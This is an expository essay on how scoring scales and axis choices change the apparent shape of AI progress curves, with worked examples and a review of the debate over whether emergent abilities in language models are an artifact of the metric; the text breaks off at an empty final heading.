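# How the choice of scoring scale shapes AI progress curves

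## How the vertical axis shapes a progress curve

A progress curve plots some measure of AI performance against release date, training compute, model size or pre-training loss. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Model size is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in it. Pre-training loss is a language model's average error in assigning probabilities to the next token (roughly, a piece of a word) in its training text, so lower is better.

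People mostly read these charts for their shape. If the line bends upward, they conclude that progress is speeding up, and if it flattens, that it has stalled. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, plots the scores of the best models on its own capability index against their release dates. It reports a gain of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. The first rate is more than twice the second, but whether progress has been more than twice as fast depends on whether a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the index.

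### What a benchmark score stands for

Most measures of performance start from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the model's accuracy. Exact match was the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and as the only metric by 40.7%.

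Researchers can't observe an AI model's capability directly. Psychologists have the same problem with personality and intelligence, and they use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles in one review presented evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

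Whoever picks a benchmark's tasks also decides, usually without meaning to, how many points each stretch of improvement is worth. This often does little harm when ranking models, but it can badly mislead readers about the shape of a progress curve. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points there means 60 more problems solved, which could happen because the new model is much better at mathematics or because it picked up one skill that solves 60 similar problems. And if many of a benchmark's tasks are about equally difficult, the scores of a model line that improves at a constant rate will rise slowly, then quickly as the models pass that level of difficulty, then slowly again.

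### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. He was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

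On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number. Any monotone transformation of such a scale, which keeps the order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps, is as good as the original. For example, hardness values of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 10 and 11.

On an interval scale, equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The only changes that preserve this are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, x′ = ax + b with a > 0. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which adding a constant would move, so the only change allowed is multiplying by a positive constant.

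Temperature shows which comparisons an interval scale supports. Temperatures of 10, 15 and 25 °C are 50, 59 and 77 °F, and on both scales the second rise is twice the first. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021), a paper on how to score search engines, gives the general rule that on an interval scale, the ratio of two differences is meaningful but the ratio of two values is not. So 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Their ratio is meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, and there it is about 1.035.

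Stevens also suggested squaring all of a scale's values as a quick test. If the scale still serves its purpose just as well, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring the scores keeps the models on a leaderboard in the same order but changes the shape of a progress curve. Scores of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive years suggest steady progress, but their squares, 1%, 4% and 9%, suggest acceleration.

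Accuracy is a ratio scale for the share of a test's questions that a model gets right, so 40% is twice 20%. But it can mislead when used to measure a different attribute, such as mathematical ability, because equal steps in one attribute need not be equal steps in another. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) argues for the same reason that anyone who wants academic job grades to represent the perceived utility of the income needs to assign them new numbers.

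Researchers disagree about how much of this scepticism should carry over to AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require an interval scale of capability, and that no such scale exists. Vaintrob, by contrast, accepts benchmark scores for loose rankings and milestones, but not for speed-ups or trend lines. She has fewer objections to measures with natural units, such as how much faster people do a job with AI help than without.

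### Acceleration, plateau and discontinuity

The gain is the change in score between two neighbouring models, divided by the time or compute that separates them. Progress accelerates when the gain rises and plateaus when the gain falls towards zero. Identifying either pattern requires comparing the sizes of score differences, which an ordinal scale does not support.

A discontinuity is a jump between neighbouring points that is unexpected given the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps in years of past progress; by that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The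 metric has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Converting a jump into years of progress requires an assumption about the earlier trend, so the researchers had to judge whether each trend was linear or exponential. If the metric in the example had been growing exponentially, by a third of a percent a year (two units in 600), the same machine would represent about 86 years of progress and a discontinuity of about 81 years. The choice makes a modest difference here but can make a large one in other cases.

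### Five models on four scales

Suppose a developer releases five models a year apart, and they score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark. The table gives these scores on four scales, with the gain over the previous year in brackets. Logarithms are natural, and "error" is the share of questions the model gets wrong.

| Year | Accuracy | Log-odds | log(1/error) | log(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
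| 1 | 2% | −3.89 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| 2 | 12% (+10) | −1.99 (+1.90) | 0.13 (+0.11) | −2.12 (+1.79) |
| 3 | 50% (+38) | 0.00 (+1.99) | 0.69 (+0.57) | −0.69 (+1.43) |
| 4 | 88% (+38) | 1.99 (+1.99) | 2.12 (+1.43) | −0.13 (+0.57) |
| 5 | 98% (+10) | 3.89 (+1.90) | 3.91 (+1.79) | −0.02 (+0.11) |
| Shape | Speed-up, then plateau | Nearly straight | Acceleration throughout | Slowdown throughout |

Each column is a monotone transformation of the others and has a simple interpretation. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 49 and grow about sevenfold every year, so progress in log-odds is steady. Someone who bears the consequences of every mistake might care more about the error rate, the accelerating column, which falls by a factor of 1.1 in the first year, then 1.8, 4.2 and 6. Someone who counts successes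 sees the same factors in reverse order, with six times as many right answers after the first year and only 1.1 times as many after the last.

The example is artificial, but its accuracy column follows a common pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes benchmark scores as roughly S-shaped when plotted against either compute or time, and uses an assumed curve of that shape to set the units of its capability index.

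The scale affects the size of a discontinuity as well as the shape of the curve. Suppose the third model is the candidate discontinuity and the two before it set the trend (AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points). In accuracy, the past rate is 10 points a year, so the third model's 38-point gain in one year equals 3.8 years of progress, a discontinuity of 2.8 years. The discontinuity is about 4.3 years in log(1/error) and two and a half weeks in log-odds, while in log(accuracy) the third model falls slightly below the trend. These differences come entirely from the choice of scale. None of the results comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for reporting a discontinuity, and a trend through two points is weak evidence anyway.

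The choice of scale also changes forecasts. Someone in year 4 who expects the latest gain to repeat would predict 126% accuracy for year 5 on the first scale and 155% on the last, both impossible. The same rule gives 98.2% in log-odds and 97.1% in log(1/error). The first and last scales are therefore poor choices for extrapolation. That leaves two sensible scales, but progress is a straight line on one and an accelerating curve on the other.

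### Why a rising series can take any shape

Like these five numbers, any strictly rising series can be made straight, convex (bending upward) or concave (bending downward) by a suitable monotone transformation.

A monotone transformation of the scores can give a rising series any other rising shape. Suppose the scores are s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ at dates t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and the desired heights are y₁ < y₂ < … < yₙ. Let f be the function that sends each sᵢ to yᵢ and joins these points with straight segments. Because both lists rise, f is continuous and strictly increasing, so it is a legitimate monotone transformation. Setting yᵢ = tᵢ turns the series into a straight line, yᵢ = exp(tᵢ) makes it convex, and yᵢ = −exp(−tᵢ) makes it concave. Similarly, an unbroken rising curve s = g(t) can be turned into any other unbroken rising curve h(t) by using f(s) = h(g⁻¹(s)), where g⁻¹(s) is the date at which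 the original curve reached the score s.

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, examine this problem in education data. They first describe an imaginary test of three cumulative skills, for which the natural marks are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The skills might be reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, or they might be literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin. Few people would space the marks the same way in both cases. Bond and Lang then analyse American reading tests. In one survey, the gap between Black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 by third grade on the published scale. The gap did not grow over these years under some of the order-preserving rescalings they tried, and grew by twice the published amount under others.

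Some rescalings are more reasonable than others, despite the theorem. The rule f in the proof is tailored to the data, so the straight line it produces is not evidence of steady progress. A transformation is easier to justify if it was chosen in advance, for a reason unrelated to the series. When a second developer's models take the same benchmark, the same rule must also apply to their scores. If those models score 2%, 50%, 88% and 98% in successive years, the rule that straightens the first series leaves the second with a first step twice as large as each of the others. Bond and Lang prefer to tie the scale to something outside the test, such as later earnings or, because the children they studied were too young to have earnings, performance on later tests. They consider the strict alternative, accepting only conclusions that hold on every scale, often too weak to be useful.

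Monotone transformations of the score preserve the order of the models, including ties, so a newer model that scores below an older one does so on every scale. A complete standstill is a tie and also appears on every scale, but a slowdown may not. The date at which a model first reaches a fixed score doesn't change either. In the table, the developer reaches 50% in year 3, whether the column shows that score as 0.00, 0.69 or −0.69. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, developed measures for school tests that likewise don't depend on the scale.

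Estimated dates between releases are less reliable because they depend on the scale. No model in the table scored 70%, and drawing a straight line between the third and fourth models to estimate when the developer "passed" 70% gives about seven months after the third release in log(accuracy) and about four months in log(1/error). An order that stays the same under every transformation still may not be the true order of ability. Vaintrob points out that one model can beat another on FrontierMath's easier tiers and lose to it on the hardest, so the ranking depends on how many problems of each sort the benchmark contains.

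### The horizontal axis

Acceleration means a rising gain per unit of the horizontal axis, so the choice of that axis matters too. Suppose that each of the five models took ten times as much training compute as the one before. On a logarithmic compute axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, the models are evenly spaced and the four shapes in the table stay the same. On a linear axis, the models are at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, and the successive gains in accuracy per unit are 1.1, 0.42, 0.042 and 0.0011 points. Accuracy gains now shrink at every step, as do the gains in the other three columns, including the one that accelerated every year.

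Logarithmic and linear axes are both legitimate. A logarithmic axis is better for showing the effect of the next tenfold increase in scale, and a linear axis for showing the effect of the next unit. The usual argument for the logarithmic axis is that developers scale up by multiplication. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written after GPT-4's release, cites Google's PaLM models, which came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

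Choosing between compute and calendar time for the horizontal axis is easier than choosing a vertical scale, because both have agreed units and the choice depends only on the question being asked. The two can still give different answers. If developers multiply their compute every year, a steady gain per year means a shrinking gain per unit of compute. When scores are plotted against release date, more frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by repeating its analysis with the best available score on each day, including days between releases, and its broad conclusions held.

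Training loss is a less familiar horizontal axis. It orders models by how well they predict text, regardless of their size or training compute, with better models at lower values. Each further reduction of the same size generally takes more compute than the last.

### Jumps and steep rises

The word "jump" is used for both a true jump and a steep but continuous rise, which look identical on most charts. In a true jump, performance goes from one level, a, to a higher level, b, without taking any value in between, however finely one samples the horizontal axis. A strictly increasing transformation f can make the gap look smaller but cannot remove it, because f(b) is still greater than f(a). If f is continuous, it also cannot create a jump where the underlying curve had none.

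A steep rise between two sampled models could be a true jump or a smooth climb. The table's scores of 12% and 50% are equally compatible with both, because no models were sampled in the year between them. The proof above can straighten any finite series, even one produced by a true jump, because there are no data between neighboring points and f can therefore compress the space between them. Rescaling cannot show whether a jump occurred. Only sampling more models in the gap can do that, and such gaps can be large, as with PaLM, whose two larger sizes differ by a factor of almost nine.

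Wei responds to an objection about emergent abilities, which researchers have reported as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The objection is that a model with 1,000,000 parameters surely would not guess at random while one with 1,000,001 scored 90%, so with enough models every curve would be smooth. Wei agrees that this is reasonable in theory, but developers do not train models at such fine spacing. Wei's main point is that performance stays flat up to some size and then rises, and that nobody who extrapolated the flat part would have predicted the rise.

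A flat stretch of this kind is a run of tied scores, which no monotone transformation can separate. If three small models all score exactly 0%, they share a value on every rescaled axis. Scoring their answers again under a different rule can separate them, for example by giving partial credit for nearly correct answers or by using the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Such a rule uses information that exact matching discards, so the new score need not be a function of the old one, and two models that tied at zero may be far apart.

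## All-or-nothing scoring and the claim that emergent abilities are an artifact

In most reports of emergent abilities, several small models score near zero and a larger one scores far above them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples, in which the smaller models typically do no better than chance.

Many of the examples involve few-shot prompting, in which a researcher puts a few solved problems into the prompt and poses a new one, without training the model further. Many of the tasks come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200. Its arithmetic task covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models on this task stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's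 LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion.

The scale at which models start to beat chance depends on the model family as well as the task. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, although both had used more training compute. Flat curves have also misled researchers. Given one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

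Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye. They labelled 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. Two of the researchers agreed on every task in the emergent group, but they concede that "near-random" is a matter of judgment.

Some of the charts have very few points in the range where scores rise. The two largest models in DeepMind's Gopher family have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, an almost fortyfold difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the smaller model scores around the 25% expected from guessing and the larger one scores well above it, so the apparent jump is a line drawn between two points.

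### How a smooth loss can produce a steep score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve gradually and that the researchers' choice of metric makes the improvement look sudden. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and his colleagues expressed this suspicion as a formula and tested it.

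Their derivation starts from the loss. Suppose that a model family's average loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The power law is only for illustration, and any smooth fall would do. The loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability of getting one token right:

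p = exp(−ℓ) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Exact match on an answer of L tokens requires every token to be right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

The alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to substitute, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so:

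edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table shows this calculation for ten-token answers. The model sizes are based on α = −0.5, an arbitrary value chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Success per token | Loss per token | Relative model size | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 10 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 43 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 180 | 60% | 0.5 |
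| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4,800 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that gets half of its tokens right produces a fully correct answer about once in a thousand attempts, so its exact-match score reflects almost none of what it has learned. Over four successive steps in model size, exact match rises at rates of about 11, 37, 40 and 22 points per tenfold increase in size, speeding up until the last step. For the same models, edit distance improves more slowly at each step, falling at rates of 3.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 tokens per tenfold increase.

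Longer answers don't make the curve steeper on a logarithmic size axis. The factor L in the last exponent has the same effect as a larger c, so it moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. With α = −0.5, requiring ten tokens instead of one moves the curve to models 100 times larger. The available models then cover a different part of the curve. Small models that are already well up the slope when scored on one token are on the flat part at the bottom when scored on ten.

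Real scores can show the same reversal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracies for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points between the first two models and by 64 between the last two. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the success rates per digit would be the cube roots of these accuracies, 22%, 43% and 93%, and the gains would fall from 64 points to 44. These per-digit rates are calculated from the formula, not measured.

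*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent account of the argument, attributes the jumps to accuracy and exact match being non-smooth metrics. This is true of the score on a single answer, which is either 0 or 1. But the expected score over many answers, p^L, is a smooth function of p, so it rises steeply over some range without actually jumping.

### When mistakes are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. A carrying mistake can spoil neighbouring digits. A language model also generates each token based on those it has already written, so an early mistake can affect the rest.

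Assuming that token errors are independent can change the predicted score a great deal. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers. If all of its mistakes fall in one answer out of ten, its exact-match score is 90%. If every answer contains exactly one mistake, the score is 0%. If the errors are independent, it is about 35%. At 99% per-token accuracy, the score can only range from 90% to 99%. The independence formula is therefore least reliable in the middle of the curve, where the score rises steeply. It can still explain why a steep rise might occur, but per-token accuracy alone does not determine where the rise occurs or how steep it is.

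### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

If the argument is right, marking the same answers by edit distance should remove the jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public API, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, and each prompt included two solved examples.

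Accuracy showed the familiar late, sharp rise when the correct answer had four or five digits, but edit distance improved steadily with model size. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as the formula predicts. These two patterns are better evidence than smoothness alone, because many explanations would predict a smoother curve under partial credit, but fewer would predict both patterns.

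Berti and colleagues object that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer's team claimed a qualitative match with the formula without a statistical test. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is one edit away but off by 7,000.

The complaint about 2724 is fair if edit distance is meant to grade arithmetic. It matters less if the purpose is to see whether the models' answers were changing before accuracy did, which they were. The shape of that change is harder to establish because no model falls between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. We can't tell from four points whether the curve is smooth or bends in that gap.

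### A score of zero on a small test

A model can also score zero because the test is too short. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest possible score above zero is 1%. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero. On 3,000 questions, that chance falls to 5%.

A model that scores zero out of 100 could still have a true accuracy of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If answers have ten tokens and mistakes are independent, 3% accuracy corresponds to 70% success per token. So a model could get well over half the tokens right and still score the same as one that has learned nothing.

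Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and found that all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, even under exact match. They plotted these results with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where the improvement looks smooth. Berti and colleagues object that much of the smoothness comes from the axis. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest.

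Both are right about the data. With the extra questions, the small models no longer all score zero, which refutes the claim that they could not do the task at all. But accuracy and its logarithm rank models in the same order, so more test questions cannot settle which is the better scale.

### Which BIG-bench metrics show jumps

Most other model families with reported emergent abilities were not open to the public, so Schaeffer's team turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly in a model family, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric. To search for jumps, they used an "emergence score" from the BIG-bench project: the difference between the best and worst results in a family, divided by the typical difference between models of neighbouring size. (More exactly, the divisor is the square root of the median squared difference.)

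At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on any task. The researchers then used the hand-made labels in Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists the cases he knew of. By those labels, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

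The 92% figure does not by itself show that the metrics cause emergence. If most BIG-bench tasks use one of those two metrics, most emergent tasks will too, whatever the cause. A better test would compare the rate of emergence among tasks that use these metrics with the rate among tasks that don't.

The count of 5 out of 39 also depends on a cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5. If the first three models had instead scored 5%, 5.5% and 6%, the emergence score would be 170. The measure depends as much on how flat the curve is before the jump as on the jump itself, so a strict cutoff excludes curves that most people would call sudden.

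Noise alone could also produce a few jumps that look like emergence, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. Schaeffer and his co-authors count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives the product as about a million.

### Partial credit that jumps too

Wei and colleagues had already tried replacing exact match with partial credit. On three emergent BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes out an answer, they plotted performance under every metric BIG-bench provided, including the partial-credit metrics BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. Performance rose sharply under all of them. In a later blog post, Wei adds that the rise comes at the same threshold, and he treats this as evidence that the metric alone does not explain it.

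Partial-credit metrics can also produce steep curves. BLEU, originally a metric for machine translation, measures what share of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the model's answer also occur in a reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If each token is independently right with probability p, a run of four is right with probability p⁴, and the geometric mean of p, p², p³ and p⁴ is p^2.5. BLEU therefore behaves roughly like exact match on an answer of two or three tokens. It can also drop abruptly to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a three-word answer identical to its reference scores 0 because it contains no run of four words.

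In simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, a metric based on shared word sequences, also falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. These results weaken Wei's evidence from BLEU and ROUGE, but they do not cover BLEURT, a trained model that rates answers.

A more serious problem for the argument is that loss does not always fall smoothly. Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. In all six, the loss improved among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But in the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. Wei singles out transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the elbow is large and hard to predict. The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly, so it cannot explain the elbow.

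### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so getting it right doesn't depend on multiplying the probabilities of many tokens. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that a lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation for emergence, because emergence also occurs on classification tasks. Schaeffer's team explains emergence on these tasks separately, using a threshold.

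On a question with two options, successively larger models might give the correct one probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their multiple-choice grades would be 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, would fall gradually from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20.

For a whole test, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark score of this kind as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. If most questions are about equally difficult, their hidden scores cross the threshold together and accuracy rises sharply, as Vaintrob describes for benchmarks in general. If the difficulties vary widely, accuracy rises gradually even though each question is marked all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing marking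 is therefore not enough to produce a steep curve on a multiple-choice test.

Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored LaMDA's answers on tasks that had looked emergent under the multiple-choice grade metric, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test, and say that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, did not look emergent under the original metric either.

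A smooth Brier curve also does not prove that a model was gradually learning to pick the right answer. Suppose a small model performs at chance on a set of two-option questions but is overconfident, giving the correct option a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. Its average Brier score is 0.49 and its average loss is 2.31. A larger model that also performs at chance, but gives every option 0.5, has a Brier score of 0.25 and a loss of 0.69. Both scores are much better, but accuracy is still 50%.

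In the LaMDA results that Wei and colleagues examined, average loss on three emergent multiple-choice tasks fell for both correct and incorrect options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the two losses diverged. Some of the smaller models' progress that accuracy did not show was therefore better calibration, which did not help them choose between the options.

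### Jumps made on purpose

To test whether a metric could create a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to computer vision, where they knew of no claims of emergence. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) of different sizes on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this share stayed low and then rose sharply as the networks grew.

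*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also produced apparent jumps in image classifiers by changing how they were scored. Networks that recognised single handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy appeared to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Similar scoring produced a similar jump in an older type of network that classified handwritten digits.

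These experiments show that a metric can produce the pattern without any sudden change in the networks. They are weaker evidence about what caused the language-model curves, because the researchers chose their metrics and cutoffs to produce the pattern, whereas exact match was in common use long before anyone discussed emergence.

### Metric-dependent, unreal or predictable

People who call emergent abilities a mirage may mean that the jump in scores depends on the metric, that it is unreal, or that it was predictable. The evidence for these claims differs, and none of them implies another.

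There is good evidence, above all from the arithmetic results, that many reported jumps depend on the metric. It is less clear how many do, and Schaeffer's team became more cautious about this. They called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities in a May 2023 preprint, but changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the published version and added that language models may have real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise concludes that metrics explain only some cases, since researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous scores and within single training runs.

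Wei also notes that on some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The formula p^L cannot produce this dip from a smoothly falling loss, because p^L rises whenever the loss falls.

A jump that depends on the metric can still be real. Wei says that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37, and that any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. If a ten-step calculation is useful only if every step is right, the rise from 0.1% to 90% in the table shows how much more often the model is useful. Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that the best metric depends on what people value, and say they know of no research on whether human judgments have thresholds of this kind.

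Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that emergence is a matter of how simple components interact to give the whole network new capabilities, and that the debate over metrics misses this. On this view, an ability could be emergent and still improve smoothly on every test.

A smooth curve drawn afterwards is not enough to show that an ability was predictable. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI covered the mirage paper under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", but the paper's tests rescored existing models and did not forecast the performance of an unseen one. A forecast would have to extrapolate success per token from small models and then convert it into exact match, which magnifies errors. If the extrapolation gives 0.90 per token, plus or minus 0.05, the forecast for ten-token answers runs from 20% to 60%, even if mistakes are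 independent. In 2023, Wei knew of no substantial evidence that smoother scores could predict exact-match results, though he said a method for doing so would be very significant. Researchers have since developed several such methods.

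## Sudden gains that remain under continuous scoring, and averages that hide them

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a sudden gain should turn gradual once researchers score the same models on a continuous measure. GPT-3's gains in arithmetic did when they were scored by edit distance. Other researchers have since found sudden gains that remain under continuous scoring, as well as smooth averages that hide many sudden gains.

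### A threshold in pre-training loss

The number of parameters is a crude measure of how far a model's training has progressed. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because its developers used more text and filtered it better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots test scores against pre-training loss.

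The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. All the models had the same architecture and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

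On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

The curve bends at 2.2 but climbs gradually instead of jumping. The flat part is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because rescaling a flat line leaves it flat. Sampling noise is also unlikely to hide much progress, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the standard error of a 25% score is only about 0.4 percentage points.

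Still, many of the models provide little evidence for the threshold. Twenty-eight had at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text, and these stayed close to chance on all four datasets. The threshold is visible only in three long training runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

### When a better Brier score is not skill

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The average probability the models gave the correct option stayed flat until it began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. But the Brier score was already improving before that threshold, which looks like the hidden gradual progress that Schaeffer's team would expect.

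Whether it is progress depends on what a model could score without reading the question. Du and colleagues add up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always gives each option 25% therefore scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

Now take any model that gives the options fixed probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ regardless of the question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, its expected score is

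0.5 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄²

A model that ignores the question can score no better than 0.75, which it gets by giving all four options equal probability, because that minimizes the sum of squares. If it is always certain of option A, it scores 1.5, and if it gives A 70% and the others 10% each, it scores 1.02. Moving from 1.5 to 1.02 to 0.75 improves only calibration, and accuracy stays at 25% throughout. The probability given to the correct option doesn't have this problem, because it averages 25% for a model that ignores the question, however confident the model is.

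A model with some skill can still score above 0.75. For example, one that is always certain and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2. The case for a real threshold on MMLU and C-Eval therefore rests on accuracy and correct-option probability, which both stayed at chance. For GSM8K, the researchers report only exact match, so the objection to all-or-nothing scoring still applies.

The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, a loss of 2.2 per token for the first model corresponds to 2.75 for the second. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on a shared public text and correcting for their different vocabularies.

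### A flat average made of opposite trends

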